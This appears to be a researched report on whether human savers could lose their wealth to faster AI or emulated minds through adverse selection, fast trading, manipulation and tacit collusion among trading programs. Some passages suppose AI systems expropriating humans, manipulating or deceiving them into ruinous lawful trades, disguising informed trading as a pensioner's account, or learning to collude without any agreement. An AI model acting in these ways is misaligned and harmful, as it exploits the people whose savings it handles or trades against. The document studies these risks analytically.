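# Can human investors keep their savings in markets run by faster minds?

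## Why might people lose their savings in an economy of faster minds?

Pensioners today live on shares, bonds and pension fund income after they stop working, and several economists and writers on artificial intelligence have suggested that all of humanity might one day do the same. In their scenario, digital minds do nearly all the work. These are AIs or copies of human brains that run on computers, so their owners can copy them and run them faster. Biological humans no longer earn wages, so they live on what they own.

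The plan works only if the savings last. The same digital minds would trade in the markets, manage the funds and build the companies that hold human money. They would think far faster than the people who own that money, and probably better. Humans might lose their wealth without anyone breaking the law.

### Hanson's em economy

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most detailed version of the scenario. In it, engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer. Hanson calls this model an em, short for emulation. Ems have human personalities and skills, and the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Copies are so cheap that competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of the hardware. That is less than a human needs to live on, so all humans retire at about the same time.

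In a talk on his book, Hanson explains that humans own all the capital when the em (brain emulation) economy begins. The economy then doubles about every month and the value of their capital grows with it, so humans retire rich on average. But Hanson expects people who own little besides their ability to work to starve unless they arrange insurance or some form of sharing beforehand. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, he urged everyone to secure assets or insurance early, because the change could come within five years of its first signs.

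Hanson has two arguments for expecting the economy to double monthly. The first is historical. The forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000 and the industrial economy about every 15, so another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. The second is based on manufacturing. Existing 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days, and if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Today extra machines add little without extra workers to run them, but an em economy could produce workers as fast as machines.

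The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) found none of this persuasive. He argued that zoning rules, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow such growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the current annual growth rate. In a reply that Caplan published in a later Econlib post, Hanson said the same argument could have been made against the jumps to farming and industry. The disagreement matters for savers because rapid growth would hide many losses.

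Nobody has built an em. Scientists have mapped every connection in the brain of a roundworm with 302 neurons, but the human brain has about 86 billion, and mapping it in that detail is far beyond current technology, according to the University of Warwick. The Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, puts human brain emulation a few decades away. Ems are a useful worked example, but the problem does not depend on them, since AI could create a large gap in speed much sooner. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that powerful AI would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, in millions of copies.

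### Why nobody robs the pensioners

Hanson compares idle human owners in an em economy to today's pensioners, who produce nothing for the rest of society. Younger people could in principle band together and take pensioners' property. They don't, partly out of affection and partly because the courts, banks and governments that protect pensioners' savings also protect everyone else's, so an attack on one group's property would endanger everyone's. If ems relied on the same institutions as humans, they would have the same reason not to take human property.

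Hanson admits that the comparison is imperfect, because workers expect to grow old, while ems do not expect to become human. But ems also lose their mental flexibility after a long career and have to retire, so they too would want retirees to be safe. In a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared humans to someone choosing a foreign country to retire in. Low prices and respect for property matter much more to such a person than sharing the inhabitants' values or matching their abilities.

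Current policy in rich countries gives some evidence for this view. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, although their labour has little market value. They see no reason why such support must end, though they understand why people might want a firmer guarantee.

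The discussion so far concerns theft, but Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argued in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that humans could lose nearly everything even if machines respected property rights. Minds much cleverer than ours could manipulate people into bad decisions, sell them addictive substances, or trick them into a series of lawful trades that left them with almost nothing. Pensioners today are safe from their neighbours partly because their neighbours are no cleverer than they are, and Hanson's comparison gives no reason to expect people to be safe among cleverer minds.

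Still, Sotala and Yampolskiy only sketch the objection in two sentences, without explaining which trades people would make or why they would keep making them after the first few losses. A person can decline to trade. The LessWrong essay *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* argues that ordinary investors already face professionals who count cars in satellite photographs of shops, yet do well by buying a broad range of shares and holding them. The essay's concern is instead a hypothetical case in which some French nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the other nobles lose their property by due process, without a revolution. An owner in that position might make no trades and still be unable to prove what he owned or check that he was receiving what it earned.

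### What savers own and how they trade it

A share is a fraction of the ownership of a company. If a company has a million shares, each one entitles its holder to a millionth of whatever the company pays out to its owners, and usually to a vote. If the company then issues another million shares to somebody else, each old share represents half as much of the company as before. This is called dilution. A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. The borrower promises fixed payments on fixed dates, and the lender gets no more than that however well the borrower does. A fund pools many savers' money to buy shares, bonds or other assets, usually for a yearly fee.

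Someone who wants to sell a share can usually sell it to a market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell. Suppose the market maker buys at $99.90 and sells at $100.10. The 20-cent difference is called the spread, and it is how the market maker earns money. A saver who bought a share and immediately sold it back would lose 20 cents.

### How long is a night?

A mind that runs 1,000 times as fast as a human experiences 1,000 years of subjective time in one calendar year. The table shows the same calculation for the speeds in Amodei's forecast.

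| Calendar time | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes |
| An eight-hour night | 3.3 days | 33 days | 333 days |
| A month | 10 months | 8.3 years | 83 years |
| A quarter of a year | 2.5 years | 25 years | 250 years |

At the typical em speed, an investor who sleeps for eight hours is away from the market for what ems experience as most of a year. Many savers look at their accounts only when a quarterly statement comes. The em managing the account experiences 250 years between statements.

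Hanson's boom is also slow in the ems' subjective time. A month is 83 subjective years for them, so an economy that doubles monthly grows by only about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, much slower than today's economy.

Hardware costs and the pace of physical processes limit what speed can do. In Hanson's model, the cost of hardware rises roughly in proportion to an em's speed, so nobody would pay for centuries of thought about how to get at one very small account, though a scheme that worked on a million of them might be worth the cost. Amodei also cautions, alongside his estimate, that the physical world limits fast minds. They still have to wait for a harvest or the result of a clinical trial.

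### Speed, information and reasoning

A digital mind could have three advantages over a human investor, and they cause different losses. Suppose a woman owns shares in a drug company and has a standing order with her broker to sell them at $50. Overnight, the company announces that its new drug works, and the shares are now worth $80. A fast trader reads the announcement and buys hers at $50 before she wakes up. The trader needed no secret information or special intelligence, because the news was public and she would have understood it if she had been awake.

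Now suppose that the company has announced nothing, but the buyer has learned from someone at the laboratory that the trial succeeded. Even if she were wide awake and as quick as the buyer, she would still sell too cheaply. Adverse selection is the economists' term for losing money to a party that knows more and trades only when the price is in its favour.

Better reasoning gives an advantage even when both sides have the same documents and all the time they want. A buyer might offer her $60 a share, payable in the bonds of a subsidiary, under a contract whose fortieth clause makes the bonds nearly worthless if the drug sells well. She has the contract but does not see what the clause does. Slower markets would help with the standing order, and disclosure rules would help with the secret, but neither would do much about the fortieth clause. In practice, speed also adds to the other advantages,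 because a mind that has the equivalent of 333 days in a single night can use that time to gather facts and to think.

### Poorer, or only a smaller owner?

People who worry about human savings often confuse absolute wealth, which is what a person can buy, with share of wealth, which is the fraction of all wealth that the person owns. If an economy doubled twelve times in a year, it would grow 4,096-fold, and the two could move in opposite directions. Someone who held only old bonds paying 5 per cent would end the year slightly richer, if prices held steady, but with about one 3,900th of their original share.

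The optimists mostly have absolute wealth in mind. In his 2009 post, Hanson promises humans a "comfortable if not central place". The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar result without relying on ems. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17*, he argues that if property rights are strong and machines can cheaply replace workers, capital earns all the income and the humans who own it become very wealthy. There is less agreement about the share of income humans would control. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimates that this share slowly falls. Caplan thinks that ems would be property and own nothing, so humans would keep all the income.

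How people fare depends heavily on the size of their losses. Suppose that human holdings grow with the economy, except for a steady loss of 0.1 per cent per subjective year to fees, bad trades or anything else. After one calendar year at 1,000 times human speed, that loss has compounded a thousand times. Humans have 37 per cent of the share they started with, but they are still about 1,500 times richer because the economy has grown so much. With a loss rate of 1 per cent, they have less than a fifth of their original wealth. The break-even rate is about 0.83 per cent. If Caplan is right about growth, the economy would not grow enough to offset even the smaller losses. In an economy that grew by 10 per cent that year, a loss rate of 0.1 per cent would cost people about 60 per cent of what they had.

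These figures assume that losses accumulate in em time, but some would not. An investor who trades once a calendar year can lose on only one trade in that year, however much the other side thinks between trades. A manager who takes a little out of the account every subjective year is far more dangerous, because many subjective years pass in each calendar year.

Caplan applied the same compounding to outright seizure. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, so many generations would pass in a calendar year that the yearly risk would be around 40 per cent. That figure implies about 100 em generations a year. With 25-year generations at 1,000 times human speed, there would be 40, and the yearly risk would still be about 18 per cent. Hanson answered that he had offered humans "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and Caplan complained that this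 did not rebut his argument. Caplan expects people to copy only docile minds, which would remove the danger. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a short assessment on his blog Bet On It, he adds that if ems were psychologically like humans, the risk would probably grow over time as they came to see themselves as a separate people.

From here on, this report assumes that nobody seizes human investors' savings, since seizure would settle the question at once. It assumes that the law stays in force and that digital minds obey it at least as well as people do now. People could still lose their savings through trades with faster or better-informed parties, prices distorted by fast traders, contracts too complex to judge, deception, dilution by new firms, and managers who keep too much for themselves. A slow investor has three main defences against these losses: an index fund, which holds everything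 on a published list in proportion to its market value; a fiduciary, whom the law binds to act in the client's interest; and the regulation of markets.

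## Why does the slower side of a trade lose, and how much?

Adverse selection means losing to someone who knows more, and it can happen without any trickery. The economist George Akerlof explained it in 1970 with used cars. Suppose half of all used cars are good and half are bad. A good car is worth $10,000 to its owner and $11,000 to a buyer, and a bad one $4,000 to its owner and $5,000 to a buyer. Owners know which kind they have, but buyers can't tell. A buyer who expects an average car will pay up to $8,000, and nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Only bad cars are offered for sale, so buyers learn to pay no more than $5,000. The good cars stay unsold, although each sale would have left both sides better off.

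The buyer mistakenly treats the cars on offer as a fair sample of all cars. A saver makes the same mistake if she offers her shares at a fixed price and assumes that whoever accepts is a typical investor, because the people most eager to accept are those who know the shares are worth more.

### How savers pay people they never meet

In 1985 Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how this problem affects prices in a financial market. In their model, a market maker trades with some people who know what the asset is worth and others who don't, and can't tell them apart.

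Suppose an asset is worth either 100 or 110, with equal chance, and that 20 out of every 100 traders know which. The other 80 trade for reasons of their own, and half of them want to buy. If the asset is worth 110, the market maker gets 60 orders to buy, 20 from informed traders and 40 from the rest. If it is worth 100, only the 40 uninformed buyers turn up. When an order to buy arrives, there is therefore a 60 per cent chance that the asset is worth 110, which makes it worth 106 on average. A market maker that charged less than 106 would lose money, and competition prevents it from charging more. By the same reasoning, it pays 104 to anyone who wants to sell.

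If m is the fraction of informed traders, the market maker sells at 105 + 5m and buys at 105 − 5m, so the spread is 10m. An uninformed buyer gets an asset worth 105 on average, so they overpay by 5m.

| Informed fraction, m | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Spread | Average loss of an uninformed trader | Average gain of an informed trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 106 | 104 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
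| 0.5 | 107.50 | 102.50 | 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 109 | 101 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 109.95 | 100.05 | 9.90 | 4.95 | 0.05 |

The market maker breaks even, so informed traders gain what uninformed traders lose. When m is 0.2, 80 uninformed traders lose 1 each and 20 informed traders gain 4 each, for a total of 80 on each side.

A recent case on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events, illustrates this process. In February 2026, one contract there paid $1 if Jeff Bezos attended the Super Bowl and nothing if he didn't. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) recounts that a member of his family mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and other members of the fraternity bet that he would stay away. The contract's price fell from about 70 cents to 30. Anyone with a standing offer to buy at 70 cents bought a contract that paid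 nothing.

### When the informed fill the market

If digital minds did most of the trading and knew more than humans about most assets, m would be close to 1. The spread would then cover almost the whole range of possible values, and a human seller would receive little more than the asset's lowest possible value.

Many humans would stop trading before that point. Suppose that every uninformed trader has some reason to trade, such as a bill to pay, and that the values of these reasons are spread evenly from 0 to 5. With 80 informed traders and 20 uninformed ones, trading costs an uninformed person 4, so only the four people with the most pressing reasons stay. The informed fraction then rises to 0.95 and the cost to 4.76, which drives out three of the four. The cost rises again, and the last one leaves. With 20 informed traders and 80 uninformed ones, the same process stops at a cost of 1.25,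 with 60 uninformed people still trading. In this example, the market survives only if the uninformed outnumber the informed at the start. The economist Hyun Song Shin reached a similar result for betting. When enough bettors have inside information, a bookmaker does best to stop taking bets, as Bartlett and O'Hara note in their review of earlier work.

However, a high m helps anyone who can wait. Market makers learn from each order and move their prices. When m is 0.8, nine out of ten orders point in the right direction, and after about four trades the market maker is at least 99 per cent sure of the value. When m is 0.2, that takes about 60 trades. Fast minds would probably finish this process before a human had read the news, and the human could then trade at nearly the right price. A slow saver's losses therefore depend heavily on how often new private information arrives, and less on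 older information, which the price soon reflects.

### The no-trade theorem

Even a saver who knows nothing about a company can learn something from the fact that somebody wants to trade with her. In 1982 Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that, under certain conditions, this inference stops all trade based on private information. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Before anyone learns anything new, the traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all.
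- They dislike risk.
- They agree on how to interpret evidence, so they would reach the same conclusion from the same facts.
- They are rational, and it is common knowledge among them that everyone accepts the proposed trade. Each knows that the others accept it, knows that the others know this, and so on.

If all four conditions hold and traders then receive new private information, they will not agree on any new trade. A trade that everyone could see benefited everyone, given what each had privately learned, would also have been an improvement before they learned it. But under the first condition, no such improvements were left.

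People still trade because the theorem's conditions often fail. A retired woman who sells shares to buy food isn't trading on information. She and the buyer can both gain, and the spread is the price she pays for the cash. A man who sells only because he thinks he can outguess the market has no such need, and he can expect to lose if the other side knows more. The theorem doesn't apply to him because it covers only people who consider why the other side is willing to trade.

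Ordinary needs like the retired woman's will keep some humans trading however wide the spread is. A later section covers whether savers can decline most trades.

### Losing to news that everyone has

In Glosten and Milgrom's model somebody has a secret. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that traders who wait with an open offer lose in much the same way to people who have only public news. Profit from acting on public news a fraction of a second before others can change their offers is called latency arbitrage. It works as follows:

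1. In New York, a market maker offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks large US companies at $100.01, and to buy them at $99.99.
2. In Chicago, the price of a contract on the same companies jumps, and the fund is now worth $100.10. Every fast trader sees this at the same moment.
3. The market maker sends a message to withdraw its offer. Nine equally fast rivals send messages to buy at $100.01.
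4. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the market maker wins only one race in ten.
5. In the other nine races, a rival buys for $100.01 what is worth $100.10, and makes 9 cents a share.

The market maker has to recover these losses from somebody. If nine ordinary investors trade between one jump and the next, and each pays 1 cent more than the fair price, together they supply the 9 cents that the racers compete for. The woman in the earlier example, who had a standing order to sell her drug company shares at $50, loses more directly, because she is in the market maker's position but is asleep and can't cancel her order.

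Competition makes traders faster without removing the profit from being first. Budish and colleagues studied price gaps between the Chicago contract and the New York fund from 2005 to 2011. Traders spent money on faster cables and computers, and the duration of a typical gap fell from 97 thousandths of a second to 7 over that period, but the profit on a typical gap hardly changed. Budish and colleagues blamed the rule that exchanges handle messages one by one, and proposed that exchanges group orders into frequent auctions instead.

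### What the races cost

For years nobody could count these races, because ordinary market data record only the winners. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, counted them using the London Stock Exchange's record of all messages, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Their sample covers nine weeks in 2015 and the exchange's 350 largest companies. They found about one race per minute per company in the shares of the 100 largest. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about 20 per cent of the value traded. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

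Each race was worth about £2 on average. Across all trading, the races cost about 0.005 per cent of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase. If other exchanges resemble London, the cost across the world's stock markets is nearly $5 billion a year. That assumption makes the worldwide estimate much less certain than the London figures.

A saver who trades a few times a year would hardly notice such a cost, and it is not obvious that digital minds would make it much worse. Humans need about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, so a mind running 1,000 times as fast would need about 250 millionths of a second, at least 25 times the most common length of a race. Simple programs on special hardware already win these races without thinking, and the time signals take to travel limits any further gains. Faster thinking would matter more over minutes and hours, when a trader has to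 work out what news means.

### Taiwan: every trade for five years

If races cost so little, most of what individual investors lose must go elsewhere. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) gives the most complete accounting, based on a record of every trade by every investor in Taiwan's stock market. The data cover 1995 to 1999, according to CXO Advisory's *Individuals => Institutions*.

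Over those five years, trading reduced the returns of individuals as a group by 3.8 percentage points a year, or $3,800 a year on savings of $100,000. Their total losses equalled 2.2 per cent of Taiwan's gross domestic product. Institutions, such as funds, banks and insurers, gained 1.5 percentage points a year, and half of their profits went to foreign institutions, according to UC Davis' *Individuals Lose Playing the Market*.

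Commissions and taxes on trading made up about two thirds of the individuals' loss, or 2.5 points. Roughly 1 point came from the trades themselves, and the small remainder came from moving into and out of the market at bad times. So better traders took perhaps a quarter to a third of the lost money, and a cleverer opponent would increase only that part.

Taiwanese investors also traded a great deal. Turnover, the value traded in a year divided by the value of the portfolio, was nearly 3 for the whole market. At that rate, a loss of 1 percentage point a year is about a third of a per cent each time the portfolio turns over. Someone who replaced a tenth of their shares each year, and whose trades were as bad as the average, would lose about 0.03 per cent a year to better traders.

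Almost all of the losses came from aggressive orders, which trade at once against an offer already waiting. Individuals who posted an offer and waited did much better, so impatience cost these investors more than slowness did. Anyone who trades at once pays the spread and also has to be right about the price.

### India: who wins when individuals lose

Newer and harsher figures come from India, where millions of people trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Most of them trade options, which give the buyer the right to buy or sell at a fixed price until a set date and often expire worthless. Patankar and Rath (2026), two officials at SEBI, the country's market regulator, studied 7.86 million people at 15 brokers, about 90 per cent of all individual traders in the market. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment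 (FY25–FY26)* reports that 87.7 per cent of them lost money after costs in the year to March 2026. The whole sample lost ₹917 billion, an average of about ₹117,000 each, or £894 at the exchange rate Bulusu (2026) uses in *Nearly 9 out of 10 retail equity derivatives traders lose money*.

Fees and taxes accounted for a smaller share of the losses than in Taiwan. They came to ₹249 billion, or 27 per cent of the net loss, and the remaining 73 per cent went to traders on the other side. Even before costs, 82.1 per cent of individuals lost money.

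Before costs, one derivatives trader's loss is broadly another's gain. Across the whole market, not just the 15 brokers, individuals lost ₹722 billion before costs. Firms trading their own money gained ₹445 billion, three quarters of which went to ten firms. Foreign investors gained ₹139 billion, and companies, partnerships and mutual funds made most of the rest.

Patankar and Rath also report that 99 per cent of the profits of trading firms and foreign investors went to those that used algorithms. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they count any firm that placed even one algorithmic order in the year as a user. The firms that used algorithms also had more capital, better models and more experienced staff, and Patankar and Rath don't try to separate these advantages from speed.

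Practice didn't help individuals much. New traders and regular traders lost money equally often, and people who traded more than ₹10 million a year lost slightly more often than people who traded little. A falling market doesn't explain the losses either, because individuals lost ₹189 billion on options between April and June 2025, when India's main share index rose by about 9 per cent.

The Indian figures don't apply to pensioners, because most of this trading was closer to gambling than saving. More than a third of the people who traded derivatives over the two years to March 2026 owned no shares, and 59 per cent of trading in index options was on the day the option expired. Still, the figures show how much people can lose in lawful trades they choose to make, and how slowly losses drive them away. About 4.6 million people who had traded in one year did not trade the next, but 2.1 million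 new traders joined.

### Prediction markets: right about the event, wrong about the price

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket make it easier to see why people lose, because each contract soon proves right or wrong. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million trades on Polymarket, worth $67 billion, between November 2022 and March 2026. Among users who made a profit, the top 1 per cent took 76.5 per cent of the gains. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, while unsuccessful traders accepted existing offers. Akey and colleagues concluded from the biggest winners' behaviour that inside information probably doesn't explain their success.

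Reports disagree on how many users lost money. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino, cites the same study and puts the share at about 69 per cent. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), which summarises a discussion with three of the study's authors, puts the share in profit at about 40 per cent. The sources may be measuring profit differently, since the researchers' published data include five measures.

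In an analysis for Bloomberg, Silverman and colleagues found that accounts that looked like automated traders had gained $131 million since the start of 2025, and that everyone else had together lost the same amount. Most of the automated accounts lost money too, but a few hundred made very large profits. The finance researcher Joshua Della Vedova found that ordinary users picked the right outcome more often than the bots, but lost money because they bought late and at bad prices. Somebody who pays 95 cents for contracts that pay $1 nine times out of ten is usually right but loses an average of 5 cents a contract.

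Fees explain only part of such losses. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found an average return of about −20 per cent. The average gives every contract price equal weight, and a third of the prices were 10 cents or less. Buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost more than 60 per cent of their money. Kalshi's fee at the time, before rounding, was at most 7 per cent of the price, so most of their loss came from overpaying for unlikely events.

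Bartlett and O'Hara's study of 41.6 million Kalshi trades shows how these mistakes keep a market open when Glosten and Milgrom's reasoning suggests it should close. They compared contracts about a single person or company, where somebody may well have inside information, with contracts about the whole economy or a market index, where hardly anyone does. The people who posted offers earned more on the single-name contracts, 1.91 cents a contract against 0.82, even though informed trading was heavier there and spreads were only slightly wider. In the worked example above, uninformed people leave when trading becomes too expensive, but on Kalshi they stayed, and so many of them overpaid for "yes" that their money covered the losses to insiders.

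All of these people lost to programs and professionals with no more than human intelligence. General-purpose AI models have traded less successfully. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a test with real money, the models lost an average of 22.6 per cent on Kalshi and 1.1 per cent on Polymarket in the four weeks to 9 March 2026. The test was short, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. But the result fits Della Vedova's finding that the profits came more from good prices and early trades than from better forecasts. People's current losses are therefore weak evidence of what they would lose to minds that also forecast far better than they do.

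### When faster traders help

Computers have also made trading cheaper. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its best prices automatically, introducing the system for different shares at different times. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld compared shares with and without it. Algorithmic trading increased, and spreads narrowed for large companies. Adverse selection also fell, because computers could update their offers before anyone took advantage of them. Market makers kept some of the benefit for a time, but investors paid less to trade.

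This is consistent with the London study, because the two studies made different comparisons. Aquilina and colleagues compared today's markets with markets designed to prevent races, and estimated that such a design would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent. Hendershott and colleagues compared automated markets with slower, more manual ones. Investors can be better off than they were with human market makers and still lose a little to the fastest machines. Narrower spreads make each trade cheaper, but they don't make a bad trade profitable. Patankar and Rath credit the big trading firms with narrower spreads in India, but individuals there still lost heavily.

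Savers can also get better prices when market makers know they are uninformed. If a market maker could be sure that a customer had no private information, it would have no reason to protect itself, and competition would push the price in the example to 105 for both buyers and sellers. Something like this happens in the United States, where many brokers send small investors' orders to trading firms called wholesalers, which often give them better prices than the exchanges display. The size of the benefit varies between brokerage accounts. Christopher Schwarz and colleagues placed about 85,000 orders, with identical orders going through several accounts at the same time, and found that the average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07 to 0.46 per cent.

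Other investors pay for part of this discount. Suppose 60 of the 80 uninformed traders in the example move to a wholesaler that recognises them. The 20 who remain face 20 informed traders, so m rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and their loss per trade rises from 1 to 2.50. The discount lasts only while wholesalers can tell informed and uninformed traders apart. A digital mind with a secret would profit by trading through an account that looked like a pensioner's. If enough digital minds did this, wholesalers would have to charge real pensioners as if they were informed too.

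## Can fast traders push prices against everyone else?

Traders with private information push a price towards what the asset is worth, while a manipulator pushes it away and profits from people who trade as if the false price were right. The manipulator must be good at predicting how other traders will react, but needs no special knowledge of the asset.

### Spoofing

A spoofer places orders and withdraws them before anyone can accept them. Suppose shares trade at $100 and a spoofer wants to sell 1,000 of them for more.

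1. She offers her 1,000 shares at $100.20.
2. She then places orders to buy 50,000 shares at $99.95, which she does not want.
3. Other traders' programs see far more buying than selling, infer that someone has good news, and raise their prices.
4. One of them buys her 1,000 shares at $100.20.
5. She cancels the orders to buy, and the price drifts back to $100.

She has made an extra $200. The trick works because market makers have good reason to learn from orders, as the previous section explained. She must also cancel quickly, because she loses money if somebody sells her the 50,000 shares first. Humans can do this with ordinary software. The London trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing futures on the main US share index.

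### Moving a small market to profit in a large one

Many contracts pay out according to a price in another market. If that market is small, a trader can lose a little money there by pushing the price and make much more on the contracts.

India's Bank Nifty index, which tracks the shares of 12 banks, was open to this. Traders can buy two kinds of options on the index. Calls pay out if it ends the day above a fixed level, and puts pay out if it ends below. On 17 January 2024, trading in these options was 353 times as large as trading in the banks' shares, measured by exposure to the index. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded the shares of all three of the largest banks.

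These figures come from an order that the Indian regulator SEBI issued against the US trading firm Jane Street in July 2025. India's National Stock Exchange circulated it as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). SEBI alleged that on 17 January the firm acted as follows:

1. The index opened about 3 per cent down after poor results from one bank. Between 9.15 and 11.47, Jane Street bought ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and futures, which are contracts to buy shares later at a set price. In the first eight minutes, the index rose by 600 points.
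2. The higher index made calls expensive and puts cheap. During the same morning the firm sold calls and bought puts, until it stood to gain as much from a fall as if it had bet ₹321 billion against the shares themselves.
3. From 11.49 until the close it sold the shares and futures again, and the index fell.
4. It lost ₹616 million on the shares and futures and made ₹7.35 billion on the options.

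A put that paid out below 47,000 cost ₹122 at 9.22 that morning. By the close it was worth ₹936.

SEBI alleged the same pattern on 14 other days. It said that on six more days the firm pushed the index only towards the end of the day, when the average price over the last half hour decides what the options pay. Three of those six days were in May 2025, after the exchange had warned the firm to stop. SEBI put the unlawful gains at ₹48.4 billion (about $503 million), or about 13 per cent of what Jane Street earned on the exchange from January 2023 to March 2025.

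### Manipulation or arbitrage?

Jane Street denies manipulation and called its trades "basic index arbitrage" in a letter to staff, reported by Tiwari and Modak. Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same thing where it is expensive. *More than arb*, an article on Risk.net, supports part of this defence. When trading opened on 17 January, option prices implied an index more than 500 points higher than the banks' share prices did. Prices in SEBI's order imply a gap of about 520 points at the end of the first minute and about 10 points seven minutes later. An arbitrageur would close such a gap by buying the shares and selling the index through options.

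However, an arbitrageur normally takes equal positions on the two sides, so that a loss on one cancels a gain on the other. Jane Street's option position was more than seven times as large as its position in shares and futures, so most of the option position was a bet that the index would fall, unless the firm had offsetting positions elsewhere. A source told Risk.net that the firm was running several strategies in parallel.

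Betting on a fall is legal, so SEBI has to show that Jane Street traded the shares to move the index. Former SEBI official Sumit Agrawal told DealStreetAsia that this means proving "not just impact, but intent". The evidence of impact is also weaker than it looks. SEBI added up the small price changes that came with each of the firm's share purchases that morning and got an upward push of about 49,000 points, more than the index's entire level of about 47,000. The total shows that Jane Street was an eager buyer, but not where the index would have been without it.

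Jane Street's lawyer told an appeal tribunal that the banks' shares rose when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). In one example from SEBI's figures, Jane Street sold ₹28 billion of bank shares and futures in the last hour of 10 July 2024, yet futures on the index ended the hour slightly higher. They might have risen further if the firm had not sold. The firm also argued that earlier reviews by the exchange and by SEBI's own surveillance department had found nothing wrong, according to Kochuveedan's *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (2026).

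The 2025 order was interim. SEBI lifted its trading ban after Jane Street deposited the ₹48.4 billion, though by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. The appeal is about which documents SEBI must hand over. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October the tribunal postponed its decision on them, and that SEBI described its case as still under investigation. More than two years after the trades, nobody has ruled on whether they were manipulation.

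### Holding back without an agreement

Traders can also keep a price wrong by competing less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at 100 is worth 112. Each share they buy raises the price by 1, and they pay the final price for every share.

| | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | 108 | 16 each |
| Both hold back | 3 each | 106 | 18 each |
| One holds back and the other cheats | 3 and 4.5 | 107.50 | 13.50 and 20.25 |

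If both hold back, they take 36 from the people who sell to them instead of 32, and the price stays 6 below the share's value instead of 4. But each could earn more by cheating, so holding back seems to require an agreement.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs can collude without an agreement. They first worked out in theory when informed traders could collude, then ran simulations that replaced the traders with programs. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as an endlessly repeated version of a trading game that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In Kyle's game, informed traders and people who trade for other reasons send in orders, and a market maker sets a price after seeing only the total.

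The programs learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps an estimate of what every possible order will earn, including its effect on later profits. It usually chooses the order with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. After each trade, it moves the estimate for that order part of the way towards the latest result.

The programs learned, without communicating, to trade less on their information than competing traders would, and made larger profits. Prices became less accurate, and trading became harder for everyone else. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two ways this happened.

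One is punishment. If the price rises further than it should, to 107.50 instead of 106 in the example, a program treats this as cheating and trades aggressively for a while, which wipes out the cheater's extra profit. Punishment works only when prices are not already too accurate and the informed traders' advantage is not too large.

The other is a shared mistake, sometimes called "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program estimates that a bold order earns 20 and a cautious one 18, and gives each new result a weight of one tenth. If one bold order loses 40 through bad luck, the estimate for bold orders drops to 14. The program switches to cautious orders and rarely tries a bold one again, so it may never get the results that would correct its estimate. Cautious orders lose less when luck is bad, so the program is less likely to abandon them. If every program learns this way, they all trade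 cautiously, even in a market where prices are accurate.

Digital minds that understood the market would probably not make this mistake for long. They might be better at the first method, because they could work out that holding back is profitable without having to discover it by chance.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so programs with no agreement or intent cannot collude. This distinction may matter in court, but a saver who sells at 106 instead of 108 loses the same amount whether or not the programs colluded.

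### Experiments with language models

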